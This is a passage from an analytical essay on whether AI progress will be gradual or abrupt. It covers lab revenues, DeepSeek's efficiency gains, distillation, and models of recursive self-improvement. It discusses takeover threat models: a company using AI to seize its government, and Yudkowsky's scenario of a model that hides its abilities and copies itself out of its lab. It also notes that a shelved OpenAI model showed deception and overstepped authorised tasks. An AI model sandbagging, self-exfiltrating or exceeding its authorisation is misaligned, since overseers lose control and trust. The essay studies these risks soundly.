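| November 2025 | Cursor | $1 billion | $150 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | $150 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | $175 million |

By February 2026 Claude Code alone was earning about 14 times as much as Christiano's guess allowed. Claude Code and Cursor together were earning at least $3.5 billion a year, so revenue from coding tools had roughly quadrupled each year since 2021 rather than doubled.

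Revenue from individual products jumped, with Claude Code going from a preview to $1 billion a year in nine months. But Copilot and Cursor had already sold weaker, partial versions of such a tool to many of the same programmers. Christiano was right about how the market would develop but badly wrong about its speed. Yudkowsky would have won a bet on "anything else", but that forecast was too loose to earn him much credit.

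### The labs' total revenue

Anthropic's total revenue grew even faster. The company said its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. That annual rate reached $3 billion in May 2025 (Ahmad, 2025, *Anthropic Hits $3 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Enterprise AI Demand Surges*). It later passed $65 billion (吕, 2026, *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*) and was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The March 2026 figure appears above, in the discussion of competition between labs.

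| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | 3 months |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | 4½ months |
| March 2026 | $30 billion | Under 2 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 3 months |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | 4 months |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | 9½ months |

Whether this counts as smooth depends on the trend used for comparison. Revenue grew 3.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026. At the previous year's ninefold pace, that growth would have taken six and a half months instead of three, so by AI Impacts' method the jump put revenue less than four months ahead of trend. If the trend had been one doubling a year, the jump would have put revenue about a year and a half ahead.

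The company's accounts are consistent with this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, after multiplying by about 2.5 in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, which suggests that customers notice differences in quality within months.

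Customers also adopt quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 businesses now pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. This supports Christiano's assumption about customers, at least for software, where nobody needs a regulator's approval to use a better tool.

OpenAI's revenue looks smoother. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. By March 2026 the company said it was taking in $2 billion a month. It has not published a filing like Anthropic's, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 2027 as the expected year of its stock market listing.

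OpenAI's revenue also grew almost exactly in proportion to its data-centre capacity, at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. If the supply of chips limits how much a lab can sell, revenue will rise smoothly even when the models improve in uneven steps.

AI abilities that earn no money can improve faster than a forecaster expects. In late 2021 Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. Christiano had warned that theorem proving was hard to forecast because so little money had gone into it. The result therefore fits his general view, although Yudkowsky's estimate was at least four times as high.

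### How revenue pays for research

Anthropic turns sales into computing power quickly. Tully reports that in the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.07 for each dollar. It then bought another $5 billion of short-term computing power, which turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the extra capacity will have served customers, so the research budget didn't grow by the full $5 billion.

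Profits are still a small part of the funding. Anthropic's free cash flow was about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, while Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised from investors, of which $131 billion is still on hand. Christiano expected most of the investment to come "in hopes of future profit", and it has. But he also guessed that AI revenues would probably be in the trillions by the time spending reached trillions, and revenues are still far below that.

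Under his rule of thumb about returns, the crazy case would be someone who spends $1 billion and then takes in $100 billion a year. Anthropic has used up about $10 billion of its investors' money and takes in $81 billion a year, a ratio of eight to one rather than a hundred to one. Its hoped-for market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion fits his rule less well, since it is 150 to 200 times that $10 billion, and he had said that a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success. That comparison exaggerates the return, because Anthropic also spent its own revenue on research and the valuation includes its cash and expected future profits.

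Sales also influence what the labs work on. 吕 attributes most of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and reports that 75–85% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. An agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computation than a chatbot answering a question, so Anthropic earns more when its models can handle longer tasks. OpenAI gets over 65% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, which may help explain why it has reportedly shifted its researchers' computing power towards ChatGPT.

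Large bills make it harder for a company to hold a model back from sale. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current revenue. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its first filing.

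### Why a lab might not sell a model

Some companies plan to skip the intermediate products. Ilya Sutskever said in 2024 that his company, Safe Superintelligence, would make safe superintelligence its first product and do nothing else until then. He said in November 2025 that the plan might change, partly because he thought it was valuable for people to see powerful AI. The company has raised about $7 billion without selling anything, which shows that investors don't always need the profits from a weaker version. But that is only a twentieth of what Anthropic has raised. A company without products can probably afford to test a new approach, but it will struggle to match the largest training runs.

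Labs also hold back models they consider unsafe. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its product line lasted weeks. Earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software.

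The law can make it easier for a company to turn down profitable sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Its directors could cite that duty if they refused such sales, although it doesn't require them to refuse.

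A lab might also keep a model to itself because using it internally is worth more than selling access to it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. When chips are scarce, serving customers leaves fewer for that work. Yudkowsky suggested that if an AI were almost able to do something decisive, its operators would delay demonstrating it to avoid unwelcome attention.

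These cases differ mainly in how long the model stays hidden. Withholding a model for two months adds about two months of progress to the next step that customers see. A company that sold nothing for five years could appear to make five years of progress in a day if it kept pace with the frontier. But the public would see a large jump only if rivals weren't already selling models nearly as good.

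## What do breakthroughs by labs with less compute show?

If the richest labs had already found the easy improvements, labs with a tenth of their computing power should rarely beat them on compute efficiency. The best-known challenge to that prediction came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then.

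### How DeepSeek saved computation

R1 is built on V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the lab kept training costs low. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The computation needed for training depends mainly on the parameters in use. The main difficulty is spreading tokens among the experts, since experts that receive few tokens learn little. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable penalty that applies when the model chooses which experts to use. The penalty rises when the expert is overloaded and falls when it is underused.

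DeepSeek also compressed the data that V3 stores about earlier tokens. A transformer refers back to this data as it processes text, and in a long text the data fills the chip's memory. V3 stores a short version and rebuilds the full one when needed, which takes more arithmetic but much less memory. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the space and move between chips faster, but rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the sensitive steps.

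R1 added reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early version wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and software checked them. Training then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely, without any human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work.

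### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with American export rules. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to DeepSeek's report, this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

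Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* finds the V3 figure plausible, and if anything high for a model of that design, since the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. The full cost of developing V3 was certainly much higher. If final training runs took a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $56 million.

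Many people compared the $5.6 million with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that in 2023 he put the cost of training a foundation model at "much more" than $100 million. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 28 months before V3 came out. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, roughly the trend Ho and colleagues measured, it falls about 13-fold in 28 months, which alone would have cut $100 million to about $8 million.

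### A missed gain or a point on the trend?

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were unremarkable. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He assumed that costs fall fourfold a year and that V3 was worse than those models by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in computation, so a model eight times cheaper after a year would be "on trend". Amodei knows what Anthropic spent, but he also runs a rival of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, which were easier to defend if DeepSeek had done nothing extraordinary.

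The table repeats the calculation with a threefold trend and treats V3 as equal to each older model. The Claude figure assumes a cost of $30 million, and the GPT-4o figure is based on an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI's o1 that Epoch AI calls speculative.

| Older model | Months before V3 | Computation or cost, compared with V3 | Saving the trend explains | Saving left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 8 | 2 times | 2.1 times | None |
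| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–10 | 5 times | 1.9–2.5 times | 2–3 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 7 | 10 times | 1.9 times | About 5 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 11 times | 1.6 times | About 7 times |

Amodei's adjustment for V3's lower quality reduces the remaining saving relative to Claude to a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, or one to four months of progress. The comparison with Llama 3 70B understates DeepSeek's achievement, because V3 was clearly the better model.

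Llama 3.1 405B is the strongest evidence of a missed gain. The remaining factor of seven equals about 21 months of progress, and Meta was one of the world's richest developers. Its engineers considered a mixture of experts for Llama 3 but rejected it to keep training stable. Google researchers had published work on such designs years earlier, and DeepSeek had published its own version, along with its compressed memory, months before V3. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

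One rich lab's mistake doesn't show that the whole field overlooked something. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in efficiency, in which case V3 did not advance the frontier. R1's lower price doesn't establish that DeepSeek was more efficient. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, but Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin.

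Investors' reaction is a poor guide too. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month before Nvidia's shares fell, so the market either was slow to react to public information or reacted to R1's sudden popularity. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives an earlier example of spending rising as computing got cheaper. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, while American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. Nvidia's quarterly sales have nearly tripled since DeepSeek's release.

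### A new optimizer

The Muon optimizer is a smaller case but harder to dismiss. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For about ten years, nearly every large model used Adam, published in 2014, or a close variant. In late 2024, Keller Jordan and a few collaborators, mostly outside the big labs, developed Muon during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's changes as a single matrix and evens out their strength in different directions, so that a few dominant directions don't drown out rarer, useful ones. Muon improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35.

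China's Moonshot then worked out how to use Muon in larger models. In February 2025 its researchers reported that Muon needed about 52% as much computation as the usual variant of Adam to get the same result. On the threefold yearly trend, halving the computation equals about seven and a half months of progress. That July Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon.

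The gain may be smaller than that. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned several optimizers with equal care and found that Muon-like methods were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer on a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A large lab may also have already had something similar.

Even so, Muon is evidence against the idea that any improvement a competent team can check on a few chips has already been found. Each attempt in the contest took minutes on eight chips, and Google researchers had published a related method in 2018. Competition did spread Muon well. Moonshot had scaled it up within about three months of Jordan's public write-up, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

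### Tiny models and ARC puzzles

ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 40% of a public set of the puzzles with only 27 million parameters. The company credited the model's two linked modules, one that works quickly on details and another that works slowly on the overall plan.

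The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, re-examined the model that August and found that it scored 32% on puzzles that had never been public. When the team replaced the two-module design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score barely changed. Most of the performance came from a loop in which the model repeatedly refined its answer, and from training on many altered copies of the puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the solutions the model was tested on.

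Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, simplified the approach further. Her Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025, has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on the public puzzles, compared with 37% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost no large labs had been pursuing models like this.

Neither small model can do anything except the kind of puzzle it trained on, so comparing its size with a general model's isn't very informative. Large models also overtook both quickly, and by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored about 90% on this version of the test. The small models show that a neglected approach can work well on a narrow measure, but we don't yet know whether repeated refinement by a small network would help a general model.

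### Learning from a stronger model

A poorer lab can also look efficient because a richer one did part of the work. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and DeepSeek showed how well it works by training smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

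The training set for these models had about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens. At o1's price, that much text would cost about $260,000, less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek spent on V3's training run. But nobody could have bought the same data from o1, because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of deliberate distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from Claude. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much of any model's ability came from training on another lab's outputs.

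Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much of a gap in computing power distillation can make up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) together. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up a several-fold gap, but probably not a tenfold one. Distillation works less well for much smaller models and for skills that no benchmark covers, and a lab that wants strong reasoning still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning of its own.

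Epoch AI also doubts that poorer labs invent efficient methods faster than rich ones. A lab short of chips has more reason to try a risky design, because it loses less if the run fails. But rich labs can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and OpenAI and Google developed most notable advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. Rich and poor labs can also copy each other, since the rich labs can read everything DeepSeek publishes.

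### Catching up costs less than leading

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) For each score on a combined benchmark, it tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach that score by each date. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year with one averaging method and about 60-fold with another. The author's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

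These rates are much faster than the threefold trend partly because they measure something different. The threefold figure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the catch-up rate also includes distillation, reinforcement learning and the benefit of knowing that a result is possible. Some of the gain isn't real, because newer models may have trained more heavily for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use less computation in training but more every time they answer. Results also depend on which model reached a level first. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Anthropic matched it about a week later with much less computation, but nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a drop of about 13-fold over the following year.

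If the computing power needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 25 months to match what the leader can do today. At 20-fold a year it would need about nine months, and at 60-fold just under seven. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so the faster rates fit much better.

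This is good evidence for one assumption of the efficient-market argument, that rivals can catch up quickly. It provides little evidence about whether the leader's own steps are small, since a large step would be as cheap to copy as a small one. A lab that only copies can't overtake the leader. Cheap copying also makes leading less profitable, which is the problem Arrow identified for research in general.

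### The American crackdown of 2026

Washington and the American labs are now trying to make catching up harder. Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which spares them from importing any, but a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. With 750 such chips, a training run the size of V3's would take about five months. Current models need far more computing power. Cornelißen also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

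OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people saying that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely. If releases are evenly spaced, a lab's newest model is on average half an interval old, so the longer interval alone would put Moonshot about three months further behind.

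Both measures have gaps. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab switching to other companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) notes that distillation could also weaken the chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers draw on work already done on American chips.

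Labs can also develop some improvements with few chips. Barnett (2025) studied 36 improvements to the first stage of training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much computation each had taken to develop. A quarter had needed almost none, and about half would have been possible under a strict limit, such as using no more than eight H100s. But among the improvements that needed substantial computation, the amount doubled every year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar split in tests on small models. Some methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times without needing scale, while others made small models worse and only broke even as the models grew. A lab with few chips would probably keep finding methods of the first kind but miss the second.

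The crackdown will test where Chinese labs' efficiency came from. If they stay about seven months behind without foreign chips or American models' answers, their own discoveries must have mattered a great deal. If they fall much further behind, they were relying on the leaders. But the result will be hard to interpret, because they are losing the chips and the answers at about the same time.

### What would count as a market failure?

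A poorer lab's success would show that the richest labs had missed an easy gain only if the gain were large, perhaps a threefold saving, which is a year of progress on the trend. The gain would also have to hold across many kinds of task at the scale of the biggest models, and the lab would have to achieve it without distilling from a stronger model. All the leading labs would have to have missed it.

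V3 appears to fail the last condition, since Meta is the only rich developer known to have been so far behind. Muon seems to have surprised more of the field, but it provided somewhere between one and eight months of progress. The tiny recursive models are extremely efficient at one kind of puzzle.

The leading labs could do most to settle the matter by publishing how much computation their models took. Without that, the best evidence is what they do after someone else publishes a method. If several of them adopted it in their next models and those models' efficiency improved by much more than usual, they probably hadn't had it before. It would be an even clearer sign if a lab with a tenth of their computing power took first place on a broad index and held it for several months while the richest labs tried to catch up. No Chinese lab has yet taken first place on Epoch AI's index.

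## Can automated research inside one lab escape competition?

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, threatens the argument's assumption that rivals can catch up quickly. Competition keeps leads short only if followers improve about as fast as the leader, and if each model helps to build the next, the lab with the best model may also improve fastest. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Labs with fewer chips also catch up partly by training on the answers of stronger models, which they can't do if a lab keeps its best model to itself and uses it for AI research.

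### When AI does the research

Economists usually analyse this loop with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. If A is how good the software is and R is how much research is going on, the software improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Because β is greater than 0, the same amount of research produces a smaller percentage gain as the software improves.

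Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R doubles whenever A does. Better software makes the next gain harder to find but also supplies more researchers to look for it. The net effect depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

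In the simple case where λ is 1, if r is 1.5, each doubling of the software takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before (2^(1/1.5)). The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the new doubling takes 79% as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the one before and 19% longer.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The frontier companies now employ thousands.

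### Estimates of the returns

The best-known estimate of r comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, measured by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. In their model, the first AI able to do all AI research could lead to dramatically better systems within months, on the same chips.

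Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Jones's formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Neither is enough alone, because extra efficiency eventually leaves research waiting for the tasks that only people can do, and extra capability spreads the same chips over more tasks.

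Tadepalli's formula can be used to estimate the first limit. With his estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would multiply research output by at most about 6, even with unlimited chips. AI that could do 90% of the tasks would raise that limit to about 370.

He measured capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months, and estimated returns of 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate for efficiency was 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, which happened in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects how little people outside the labs know about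 that rate.

### Chips for experiments

These estimates count the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need to test their ideas, which may matter more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a calculation in which research depends about two-thirds on experiments and one-third on labour. In that case, doubling the AI workforce without adding chips raises research output by only 26%. The returns also fall to a third, so an r of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and progress slows down.

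Whether research works like that is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace chips in one model but not in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, so the truth may lie between the two.

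Past gains in compute efficiency also relied on growing training runs. Forethought cites an estimate that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if the runs had stayed the same size.

A shortage of chips might also limit how far research speeds up, while still letting it speed up at first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the version of this argument that economists tend to make, using a parameter ρ that is more negative the harder it is to replace chips with labour. At a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If chips and labour count equally, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), or 32 at −0.2 but only 4 at −0.5. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson used −0.5 in an earlier model.

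Even the lower limit would matter a great deal to rivals. If the leader worked four times as fast as before while a competitor kept its old speed, the leader would gain nine months of ordinary progress on that competitor every three months. A lab can therefore escape competition without an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on the same chips and staff.

### The same delay, a growing gap

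A leader's advantage in ability can also grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a leader's AI doubles in ability after 12 months, then after another 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and a rival follows the same path three months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
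| 18 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 times |
| 22.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |

The rival is always three months behind the leader, but that gap grows from a quarter of a doubling to one and a half doublings by the end. Neither lab ever makes a sudden jump, so the frontier can advance continuously while the leader widens its lead.

If the pattern continued, the doublings would take exactly 24 months in total, at which point the leader's ability would be infinite and the rival's would be 8. Ord shows that no real process does this, because each AI takes some time to help build a better one, and growth can't become infinite unless that time falls towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, twice as long as the fourth doubling in the example. To double that fast, a lab would have to improve the same model repeatedly after its main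 training, or make training much faster.

The example is also steeper than the estimates of r support. In Jones's formula, doubling times halve only if ideas never get harder to find. With r at 1.5, the four doublings would take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and the leader would end up 1.4 times ahead. At Tadepalli's 1.07, it would end up 1.2 times ahead, about the same lead it started with. Ord objects that these models include only efficiency gains, while an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, so the real curve may be steeper.

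The leader's advantage depends heavily on whether the rival can also accelerate. If the rival kept doubling every 12 months while the leader accelerated, it would be behind by a factor of 5.2 after 22.5 months and would need another 28.5 months to reach the level the leader had at that point.

### Kokotajlo's claim and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. He argued that this could happen even in the future Christiano described, which is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project would have such a lead at 30% or more.

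He drew his evidence from military history. Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, a lead of four months to three years would be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast. Spying and leaks would not speed up as much, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

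He later decided that a key step was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company keeps 100 ideas secret. Its lead is one year if its rivals find 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks if they find 1,000.

Kokotajlo compares projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating along a slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, as in the example above. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind pushes both cars equally, and the lead in time shrinks greatly. He concluded that a takeoff with many participants tends to prevent a decisive advantage.

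The correction weakens his original argument but leaves two ways to reach the same result. One is that a conflict happens at a particular time, so the outcome may depend on the ratio of abilities at that time rather than on how many months the loser would have needed to catch up. A commenter raised this point, and Kokotajlo replied that a better model would probably tie the advantage to the lead in ideas.

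The other is that much less than 90% of a lab's progress will come from public sources if its own models produce most of its new ideas and it publishes few of them. Kokotajlo still thought that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. OpenAI had 28% of the computing power of the five largest American developers at the end of 2025, though much of that served customers and the other four together had far more. Today's leads of weeks to a few months are also at or below the bottom of the range Kokotajlo thought would be enough.

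Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that it would need less time to do so as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that he was imagining a company using AI to take over its own government, perhaps after its AI had taken over the company.

### Mediocre before great

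Christiano's general reply to the worry about self-improvement is that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. Several labs would then have the mediocre kind, and research would speed up across the industry before runaway progress could happen inside one lab.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much time would pass between a mediocre self-improving AI and a much better one. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change separates a dying reaction from a growing one. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but perhaps only a month or an hour earlier. In one of his scenarios, a company uses a model on a dozen other projects, then tries it on itself. The result is good enough that the excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and that version learns to hide what it can do and copies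 itself out of the company.

The growth model supports part of each position. There is a threshold, as Yudkowsky says, because progress slows on one side of it and speeds up on the other. But crossing it need not change much at first. A nuclear reactor goes through thousands of rounds very quickly, so a gain of 0.1% a round soon adds up. In a lab that completed four rounds a year, the same gain would take 173 years to produce a doubling. A sudden escape requires either a large gain in each round or very short rounds. Rounds might be short enough if an AI rewrote its own software instead of training a successor.

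*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the industry is to this threshold. It calculates that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, but the threshold requires 4. The paper calls this calculation rough and adds that the gain per point has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

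Christiano's mediocre stage has arrived. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, and other leading labs have moved the same way. The rise took 16 months, much longer than Yudkowsky's month but much shorter than the years of economic growth Christiano expected in between.

### What the labs report

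The three leading labs have each published figures that measure different things. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents' success rate on all such work could be lower.

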